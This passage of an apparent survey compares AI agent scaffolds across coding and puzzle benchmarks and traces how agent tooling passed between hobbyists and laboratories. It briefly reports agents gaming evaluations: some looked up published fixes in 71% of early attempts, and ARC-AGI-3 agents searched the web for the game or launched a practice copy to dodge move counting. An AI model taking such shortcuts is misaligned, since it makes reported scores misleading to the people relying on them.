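In their main experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the 100-line mini-swe-agent. They blocked internet access because in early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of their attempts. All seven models attempted the 45 hard tasks, and four also attempted the other 445 tasks that could be scored. The table gives pass rates on this larger set, with two numbers where there were two runs.

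| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-swe-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Comparing three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models gives twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% confidence interval excludes a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differ by 0.2 points, although Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-swe-agent fits on a few pages.

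The DeepSeek column shows why one run isn't enough. In the first run, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-swe-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which was statistically significant for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold switched a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model switched 26%. Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold was better at particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, two scaffolds got different results on a task in both runs in 12 cases. The same scaffold did better both times in five of them, and the order reversed in the other seven, which is about what chance would give.

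With only 45 tasks, though, the experiment could easily miss a real difference. Two runs disagree on about six tasks, and all six would have to favour the same scaffold for the result to be statistically significant. Even with 445 tasks, a single pair of runs can't reliably detect a difference below about 5 points. Liu and Han's data therefore don't rule out small improvements.

They also found exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds. When a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Reaching the length limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and all but one failed. Leaving out the tasks on which a scaffold hit a limit roughly halves the gap, so the length limit probably explains a large part of it.

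OpenCode also had the largest lead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20, an average gap of 14 percentage points. On the other 445 tasks, the gap with the same model was under 2 points. Luck probably inflated the 14-point lead, since it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

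Individual features of a scaffold made little difference either. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks. Liu and Han also tested it without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a release from a year earlier, and every variant solved between 34 and 37. They cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, though token use nearly doubled.

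Scaffolds differed much more in cost, at least with some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive scaffolds were only 8% apart. One reason is the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold sends with every call, which take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. But mini-swe-agent still used the most tokens of the three with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104 and each step resends the growing history.

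### Other tests of working scaffolds

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 longer programming tasks, using three coding agents (mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi). GLM-5.3's three scores were within 0.9 points of each other and Kimi K3's were within 1.7, but Inkling scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

They then worked out how much of the variation in individual results each factor explained. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all of the remaining 65% was variation in how a particular run went on a particular task. The model's share is small because all three models solved most of the tasks, and so differed little, and because a single pass or fail depends a lot on luck, so the 2.7% doesn't show that the choice of model hardly matters.

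By contrast, the scaffold had little effect on average scores in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing an appointment or checking a bill. Each pairing made 900 attempts, so most of the luck averaged out. For the eleven models that ran in every scaffold, the model explained 95.7% of the variation in average scores and the scaffold 0.36%. The other 4.0% came from how well particular models and scaffolds suited each other, plus leftover noise. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that was one of the five scaffolds. It came first by only a hundredth of a point, so bias is not much of a worry.

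The model's share is so large partly because some of the eleven models were weak. Among the five best, the model explained 65.6% of the variation and the scaffold 16.5%. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.9 points. The average scores of the three leading models were within 1.1 points of each other, so someone already using one of them can gain more by avoiding an unsuitable scaffold than by switching to another of the three.

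Some of these gaps come from how agents present their answers. One task asked the agent to pick a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that supported the choice. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name the right files. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in OpenAI's Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the requirements for naming sources and handling outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first.

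An elaborate scaffold can make a model perform much worse if the two are poorly matched. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-swe-agent with three fuller scaffolds on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the fuller scaffolds raised the score of any of the four models tested, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-swe-agent. This model also broke existing tests much more often in all three fuller scaffolds. When two scaffolds both suit a model, however, the choice between them may not measurably change the results. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of bug fixing in a specialised language for business software, switching between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot made no significant difference with either of two models, while switching models did.

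In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked whether its own scaffolds were making models look weaker than they were. Sceptics suspected this because so much work had gone into Claude Code and Codex. METR estimates a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 again in Codex, then compared the results with those from its own scaffolds across many random resamples of the data.

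Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in about half of the resamples (50.7%), and Codex beat Triframe, METR's other scaffold, in only 14.5%. Unlike the simple loop, Triframe calls the model once before every action to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions and several more times to rate them. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, which people normally use while watching and replying. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, although no user was present.

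*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a smaller test of two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, run once each. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance. The paper also reports that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. That ratio is hard to believe because Goose's figures work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few for its instructions and a growing history. Goose probably counts tokens differently, and Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes.

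### Two experiments with large effects

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports a gap of 28 points for a single model. Starace, an independent researcher, registered predictions in advance and then ran five models on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The experiment used three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the basic loop of reasoning and acting.
- A reviewing scaffold, in which the model plans, acts and rates its progress in separate roles.
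- A plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered the Level 2 questions correctly in 56% of attempts with ReAct and 84% with the reviewing scaffold. The strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

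The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in handling web errors from Anthropic's service. For Opus, the fault mostly affected the reviewing and plan-first scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong is unfair to these scaffolds and reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may be too generous, because the questions that required the most web pages may also have been the hardest.

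The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a browser that the model had to navigate page by page, while the reviewing and plan-first scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the tools and the loop. The reviewing and plan-first scaffolds helped Opus by similar amounts, which suggests that the tools accounted for much of the improvement, although both scaffolds also began with a plan.

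Some sizeable differences remain even between the two scaffolds with equal tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% on Level 2 with the plan-first scaffold and 75% with the reviewing one, though the confidence intervals overlap. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 23% on the easier Level 1 questions with the plan-first scaffold, clearly worse than with either of the others. GPT-5.5's scores varied by just 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2 across all three scaffolds.

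Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, mainly because of the cost. A scaffold that requires a written plan may then replace reasoning that the model would normally do by itself. A small test by Liu and Han also suggests this. When they switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-swe-agent, but rose by 2 or 3 points, within the noise, in Claude Code and OpenCode.

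In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) deliberately made context scarce and compared two versions of Yuj, a scaffold Lewis built. The plain version keeps the whole conversation in the prompt and stops when the context window is full. The modified version starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the beginning and end of each old result and leaves the newest four whole. It also tells the model to try something else if it keeps repeating a failing command. The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved.

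| Context window | Plain version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Lewis ran each version only once, but noise can't explain the result for the smallest window. The modified version solved 34 tasks that the plain one failed, and failed only five that the plain one solved. Lewis then used the same settings with three other models in the smallest window, and all three solved more tasks. Devstral, for example, went from 22 to 53. The 11-task difference in the middle row falls just short of statistical significance.

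The plain version is a weak baseline, however, because it stops when its window is full, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history. Stopping early also meant that it made fewer calls to the model, 3,280 against 6,517 for the modified version. Even the modified version solved 72 tasks in the smallest window, compared with 102 for the plain version in the largest. Lewis recovered about half of the performance lost to the small window, but didn't raise it above what the model could achieve with enough room.

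### When a scaffold matters

Most of these results suggest that a scaffold matters when it supplies something the model would otherwise lack. In Lewis's experiment, the scaffold supplied room to keep working. In Starace's, it probably supplied a search tool and perhaps a planning step. In Liu and Han's, it supplied Qwen3.8-27B with a prompt to continue after a reply broke off. This remains an interpretation, because no single experiment has varied context, tools and reasoning together and repeated the runs.

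A scaffold sometimes scores poorly because it isn't fully connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Because both scores come from the same scaffold, the 54-point difference isn't evidence that one scaffold is better designed than another.

A model with a command line, a large context window and trained reasoning has nearly everything it needs for a typical programming task. It can search, edit and test from the command line, so special tools for those jobs mostly save some steps. Overflowing the context window also does less harm when the window is large. On the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-swe-agent overflowed a window of 131,000 tokens in 11 of 45 attempts, but the other two scaffolds solved only three of those tasks.

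Public leaderboards seem to contradict this. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold and 80.2% in TongAgents.

Gaps this large probably aren't just noise, because each entry averages five attempts per task. But developers choose what to submit, may give their agents different budgets, and can tune their scaffolds on the same public tasks that determine the score. The gap between best and worst also grows as more scaffolds enter. How often a model runs out of time can also differ between scaffolds. GPT-5.3-Codex timed out in 20.7% of its attempts with the Terminus 2 scaffold and scored 64.7%, while with Mux it timed out in 8.1% and scored 74.6%.

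How well a scaffold suits a model is harder to predict than the effect of a missing tool. Claude Code worked poorly with GPT-6 Astra in ShellBench, and in Liu and Han's experiment OpenCode was the best choice for one model and the worst for another. Training may be part of the reason, since companies tune some models and scaffolds to each other. A developer can find a bad match only by testing it, which takes access to the model and some money but not a laboratory.

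### Changing the model instead

Several of the experiments allow a direct comparison between changing the scaffold and changing the model. Liu and Han also give figures from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, who ran most combinations once. The table shows gaps between the best and worst scores, in percentage points, except in the top row.

| Experiment | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
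|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, share of outcomes that switch on hard tasks | 13% | 26% |
| Vats and Golev | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9 to 7.5 | 6.1 to 12.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| Koc and colleagues, five best models (median) | 9.9 | 15.2 |
| Koc and colleagues, eleven models (median) | 6.2 | 45.7 |

The right-hand column depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Including a weak model makes the effect of changing models look larger, as the two rows for Koc and colleagues show. In every row, though, changing the model makes a larger difference than changing the scaffold.

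The survey by Guo and colleagues shows how much existing scaffolds improved with newer models. SWE-agent with its added tools solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. mini-swe-agent rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures come from leaderboards and company reports, and settings such as the amount of reasoning sometimes differ, but the gains of 24 to 30 points are far larger than any that experiments with settled results on the same benchmarks have found from swapping one good scaffold for another.

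On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold made a bigger difference to older models than to newer ones. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, which follows fixed steps to find the fault, write a repair and check it. That gap is comparable to the gain from a new generation of models. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 64.9% to 72.4% across three open scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-swe-agent and 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands. Anthropic reported 80.9% for the same model with its own scaffold.

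The survey also reports a 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the lowest score is labeled with the date of an earlier release of that model. Without that score, the range is under 5 points. High scores also leave less room for differences, so the narrowing may partly reflect an easy benchmark. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 give reason to doubt that the narrowing holds for every kind of task.

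SWE-agent is an example of how an outside contribution can lose its advantage. In 2024, its academic developers showed that a better interface for reading and editing files could substantially raise a fixed model's score. Some of them later made mini-swe-agent, which drops the special interface and has the model use ordinary commands. Newer models do well without the special interface.

### A scaffold compared with none

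Almost all of these experiments compare one working scaffold with another, so they can't measure how much a model gains from having a scaffold at all. Without one, a model would solve almost nothing on SWE-benchVerified unless a person copied and pasted code for it.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, Guo and colleagues list a "model only" score of 13.1% for GPT-4o and a score of 54.6% in a scaffold called WebOperator. The weakest scaffold listed for GPT-4o reached only 19.2%. GPT-4 rose from 14.9% to 33.0% with its best scaffold. The "model only" setups presumably still had a minimal loop, because otherwise the models couldn't have clicked on anything, so these comparisons may understate what a scaffold adds.

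## Cases where outsiders got more from a model than its maker had shown

A few outsiders have multiplied a model's score without changing the model, in one case from 5% to 43%. They did this on puzzles, contest mathematics and simple games, mostly by having the model do far more work on each problem than usual and checking its output. By comparison, swapping one good coding scaffold for another seldom changes a score by more than a few points.

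### 8,000 programs for each puzzle

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, spent six days getting GPT-4o to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark unrelated to the ARC exam questions mentioned earlier. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists a 5% score for GPT-4o without help on a set of unpublished puzzles.

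Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method. Take an invented puzzle in which every blue cell moves one column to the right:

1. The scaffold gives GPT-4o the grids as images and as text. The text lists which cells each shape occupies and which cells change, because GPT-4o often misreads grids in images.
2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program that applies it, following worked examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand. The scaffold collects about 5,000 programs this way.
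3. The scaffold runs every program on the example grids. A program that moves the blue cells two columns fails.
4. The scaffold picks the 12 failures that came closest, shows GPT-4o how their output differs from the correct grids, and asks for about 3,000 corrections in total.
5. The programs that got every example right vote on the new grid, and the scaffold submits the three most common answers.

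Greenblatt measured the contribution of each part on 100 public puzzles.

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | about 8,000 | 50% |

Doubling the number of programs added about 3 points, so each further 3 points required as many new programs as all the earlier ones combined. Greenblatt estimated that, without corrections, the best prompt would need 100,000 programs to reach 50%.

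GPT-4o may have seen the public puzzles in training, but memory can't explain the 43% that ARC Prize measured on the unpublished ones. Chance can't either, since the margin of error on 100 puzzles is about 5 points. Greenblatt first called the public score a record, then learned that an earlier entry had done about as well on those puzzles. The earlier entry affects Greenblatt's place in the contest, but not the findings about GPT-4o.

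Greenblatt provided the procedure and the descriptions of the grids, and spent around $40,000 on calls to the model, including inefficient early experiments. GPT-4o guessed the rule for each puzzle and wrote the code, which was checked against the puzzle's example pairs. Random Python programs would almost never pass the examples, as Greenblatt points out, so the model must often have come close to the rule by itself.

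Some readers objected that a human had studied the benchmark and devised an algorithm for it. A human did design the procedure, but it contained no rules for the test puzzles, so GPT-4o had to find each one. The first 37 points came from drawing thousands of answers and keeping those that passed a test, which is elicitation. The corrections are partly an addition, because they gave the model information about the errors in its programs.

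### Later entries on the same puzzles

According to Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Greenblatt's post prompted Berman, who ran a small start-up, to try the same benchmark. It was Berman's first AI research project. Berman's scaffold had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, kept the ones that did best on the examples, and prompted the model for variations on them over several rounds. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this raised the model's score from 14% to 53.6% with at most 500 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $2,900, or about $29 a puzzle.

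The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with rules that were often too complicated to write neatly in Python. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes replacing the programs with instructions in plain English. Grok-4, a model from xAI, wrote up to 40 sets of instructions per puzzle, and other copies of the model followed them on the examples to test which worked. This method scored 29.4%, at a time when no model had passed 16% without help. The leaderboard lists a cost of $3,648.

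In late 2025, the company Poetiq used a loop that repeatedly improved Gemini 3 Pro's answers. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle, so the method did not depend on a quirk of one model.

Gains like these may be specific to the benchmark. The Decoder reports that one observer objected that Poetiq's approach is specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to other problems. ARC Prize likewise describes the refinement scaffolds it has seen as domain-specific. Greenblatt warned in 2024 that a lot of work on elicitation could greatly raise ARC-AGI scores without helping on more realistic tasks.

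### Checking Olympiad proofs

Unlike an ARC-AGI puzzle, a mathematical proof usually doesn't come with examples to test it against. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro check its own work. They gave it the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without web search or other tools.

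Gemini first writes a proof. It almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens at this stage, so the scaffold prompts it to review and improve the proof, which gives it a second allowance. The scaffold then uses a separate prompt to make the same model act as a strict grader, listing every error and gap without repairing any. The model revises the proof in response, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes all five checks.

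The procedure solved five of the six problems with Gemini. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had previously had Gemini write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best, and human graders gave those 31.6% of the points. The procedure also solved five problems with Grok-4 and with GPT-5, which scored 21.4% and 38.1% in MathArena's test. All three models failed on the sixth problem.

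MathArena's test also allowed many attempts, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. Each of its 32 attempts had to stop at the thinking limit, while Huang and Yang's loop let the model keep working on one proof. They don't report how much of the gain came from checking and how much from additional thinking. Their scaffold did make the model act on its own criticism, unlike AutoGPT's.

In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang's prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Finding a technique that works is part of solving a problem, so these hints gave the model some of the solution. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still got solutions. This took more computation, but they don't state how much.

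MathArena then ran their published code on a contest for university students held after the code was released. Gemini's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human contestants. This is better evidence than the Olympiad result, because other people ran the test and nobody could have tuned the prompts to the problems.

On 21 July 2025, the day Huang and Yang submitted the first version of their paper, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the same Olympiad. It used Deep Think, a mode that applies more computation to each answer. The research group Epoch AI thought that public models already had much of what they needed to solve such problems, and that Deep Think had simply realised this potential. Huang and Yang showed that people outside Google could realise it too.

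They also had some help from laboratories. xAI paid for their use of Grok-4, and Google DeepMind paid for the Gemini calls in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a follow-up on physics Olympiad theory problems.

### Puzzle games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules by playing, and is scored on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the plain scaffold that ARC Prize used to compare models, but outsiders soon got nearly perfect scores from it on the same 25 public games.

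| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard scaffold | 13.3% |
| The same, with two OpenAI settings switched on | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's scaffold | 85.1% |
| Rodionov's scaffold, with notes in text | 96.0% |
| Rodionov's scaffold, with a tested simulation of the game | 98.8% |

The third figure comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which was written at one of the world's largest companies. Sergey Rodionov, who worked at the much smaller SingularityNET, paid $1,800 for nine ChatGPT subscriptions, which covered 21 complete runs through the games with three models.

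Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of the scaffold mattered. In the simpler version, the agent wrote down what it believed the rules were. In the full version, it also wrote a program that simulated the game and was told to replay its past moves in the simulation, correct any mismatch with what had happened, and simplify the program regularly. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the full version scored only 2.8 points higher and used more than three times as many tokens by Rodionov's weighted count. At the next setting down, it scored 6.6 points higher. Rodionov ran each combination once.

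Most of the rise from 13.3% therefore did not come from the simulation. Both versions ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and could write and run Python. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies another cause in the standard scaffold, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history, as OpenAI already did in ChatGPT and Codex, raised the score to 38.3%.

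This makes 13.3% a poor measure of what OpenAI had made available. Much of the outsiders' success came from putting the model in a scaffold like the one OpenAI had trained it for and giving it a way to run code.

The public games have other weaknesses as a test. They came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training data may include them, and outsiders report their own scores. A scaffold can also contain the solution. ARC Prize once entered one with as much human intelligence built in as possible, and it scored 95.3%. Agents may also find shortcuts. While developing the system described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), Rodionov found that an agent could identify the game and search the web for it, or start a second copy to practise on without the moves counting. Rodionov blocked both shortcuts before the runs in the table, but a less careful developer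 might have reported scores that relied on them.

### How long the leads lasted

The table compares each outsider's result with a later or simultaneous result from a laboratory's model without an outsider's scaffold.

| Outsider | Model | Before | After | Laboratory result | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | 43% | o3-preview, 75.7% | about 6 months |
| Berman, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 53.6% | o3-preview, 75.7% | 2 weeks |
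| Huang and Yang, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems | Gemini Deep Think, gold standard | none |
| Berman, September 2025 | Grok-4 | 16% at most | 29.4% | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% | under 3 months |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | 6 days |
| Rodionov, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 98.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | about 7 weeks |

These gaps are between public announcements, so they probably overstate the outsiders' lead. OpenAI must have been well advanced with o3 when Berman's first entry appeared, two weeks before o3's score, and with GPT-5.2 when ARC Prize announced Poetiq's results, six days before OpenAI published GPT-5.2's. The outsiders were ahead of what laboratories had released, but nobody outside the laboratories can say whether they were also ahead of what was running internally.

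Laboratories sometimes spent more than outsiders to catch up. Berman reports that o3-preview cost $200 per puzzle, about seven times as much as the Claude scaffold it beat. A model tested without a scaffold may also have had special preparation for the benchmark. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it, and concluded that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data.

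GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to dismiss because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports it for games that are not public. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of keeping its reasoning and compressing its history, but at most 62.7% in the standard scaffold.

Outsiders can also put their scaffold around the newer model. Poetiq did this with GPT-5.2 and reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2, about 20 points above the model's own score. Poetiq's result was not on the official hidden puzzles. By the end of February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, according to Imbue (2026), another company that built a scaffold for the benchmark.

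### Whether the laboratories were trying

In 2024, outsiders faced little competition on ARC-AGI. GPT-4o's 5% came from a test by ARC Prize with minimal prompt engineering, so it doesn't measure what OpenAI could have achieved with some effort. Greenblatt later admitted he had not expected OpenAI to work on the benchmark specifically, and outsiders lost their lead once it did.

That explanation fits Poetiq less well. During 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI scores for their models, so they were following the benchmark when Poetiq beat Google's published figure for Gemini 3 Pro. But Poetiq could spend $31 on a puzzle to set a record, while a company that sells a general model has to keep ordinary answers affordable. Google also offered Deep Think to customers who wanted more computation. On one ARC-AGI puzzle, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens, compared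 with 96 for Gemini 3 Pro. It was already well known by then that more computation could improve answers. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, ARC Prize noted that its gains from additional computation closely resembled Greenblatt's.

OpenAI seems to have been slow to investigate the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. It published its explanation on 29 July 2026, two weeks after Rodionov's entry appeared on the leaderboard, and wrote that the scores had puzzled it. OpenAI already had the remedy in its own products but had not applied it to this test.

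Mathematics is an example of what happens when a laboratory does try. By July 2026 OpenAI had added the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding question about covering networks with loops, to the famous problem its model solved in May. On 6 October it released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. No outsider's scaffold has produced anything on that scale. An outsider can try a public model on one problem after another, but OpenAI can also use unreleased models and doesn't pay retail prices for computation.

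The cases suggest that outsiders get more from a model than its maker does mainly when the maker has not yet tried, or when it knows that more computation would help but won't pay for it.

### The attempts nobody reports

These cases were chosen because they succeeded. As with prompting tricks, people seldom report their failures, so the cases can't show how often such efforts succeed. The 2025 ARC Prize contest gives some idea, because its count includes the teams that did poorly. It received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the fifth-place team scored 6.53% on ARC-AGI-2. The teams couldn't use the laboratories' best models and had little computing power, so people who can pay for better models may succeed more often.

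Selection is less of a problem for the claim that the models had more ability than their first scores suggested. A gain of nearly 40 points on unpublished puzzles is far too large to have come from picking the luckiest of many useless attempts, and one such gain is enough to show that an ability exists.

But the successes come from an unusual kind of task, one whose results can be checked. According to ARC Prize, AI systems can reliably automate a task when the model knows enough about the subject and the task gives feedback that a program can check. Greenblatt and Berman got that feedback with every puzzle, and the games gave it after every move. Huang and Yang had to rely on the model's own judgement, but a careful reader can still check a proof line by line. None of the outsiders worked on tasks that are harder to check, such as judging whether a business plan is sound or whether a week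 of research has gone in the wrong direction.

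## How agent methods passed between hobbyists and laboratories

Since 2023, methods for building agents have passed back and forth between hobbyists and laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI both built versions of a loop that a programmer outside the laboratories had published, and OpenAI hired the author of a popular open-source assistant. Hobbyists came to rely on two interfaces that laboratories designed to connect models to tools. Meanwhile, laboratories trained their models to do much of what scaffolds had previously done.

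### How models learned to call tools

In early 2023, a scaffold had to find the model's commands in ordinary text. Agents built with LangChain typically prompted the model to write a tool's name after "Action" and its input after "Action Input", then searched the reply for those labels. If the model wrote "I'll look up the weather now" instead, the program found no command and the run could end in an error. AutoGPT's fixed response format had the same weakness.

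If 3% of replies are unreadable and the program doesn't retry, 20 calls in a row all succeed only 54% of the time, compared with 98% if 0.1% are unreadable.

OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023. The developer describes each available function in a standard form, and a model fine-tuned for this replies with a function's name and arguments in a format that programs can read. In a recent example from *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B receives a description of a function for writing files and has to put its call between fixed markers. Mistral and Granite models open a call with different markers. Scaffold authors used to request such a format, but companies now train their models to produce it, each in its own version.

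Paul Gauthier, who wrote the coding tool Aider, tested the new function-call format in July 2023 and found that OpenAI's models wrote worse code in it than in plain text.

OpenAI had already built WebGPT and ChatGPT plugins when AutoGPT came out, so it didn't need hobbyists to show it that models could use tools. But it probably learned from AutoGPT and LangChain how many developers wanted tools through the API.

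Function calling defines how a model requests a tool, but developers still have to connect the tool to the scaffold. If five agents each need to reach 20 services, developers may have to write 100 connections. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to avoid this. Each service provides one server and each agent one client, which makes 25 pieces of software. According to *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex app supported MCP by June 2026, so OpenAI had adopted a rival's standard. In November 2026 Anthropic was still extending Claude Code's MCP support, and listed a change that moves long-running tool calls into the background (Anthropic, 2026).

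LangChain adopted both interfaces. Since developers no longer needed a library to extract commands from text, LangChain's makers turned to LangGraph, a framework for controlling the steps of long-running agents.

### Whether hobbyists had coding agents first

Aider has been public since mid-2023. It runs in a terminal, sends the model the relevant parts of the user's project, applies the model's edits to the files and records each change in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Anthropic released Claude Code more than a year and a half later, in February 2025, and OpenAI launched its command-line version of Codex that April, a date that Bolin confirms.

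But the early Aider was closer to an assistant than an agent, because the user asked for each change and decided what to do next. In 2023 OpenAI also had a similar mode, in which ChatGPT ran its own Python code, read the error messages and tried again, but it worked on uploaded files rather than in a programmer's own project. Gauthier was ahead of the laboratories with a product, but they probably knew as early as he did that a model could edit code and respond to errors.

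### The Ralph loop

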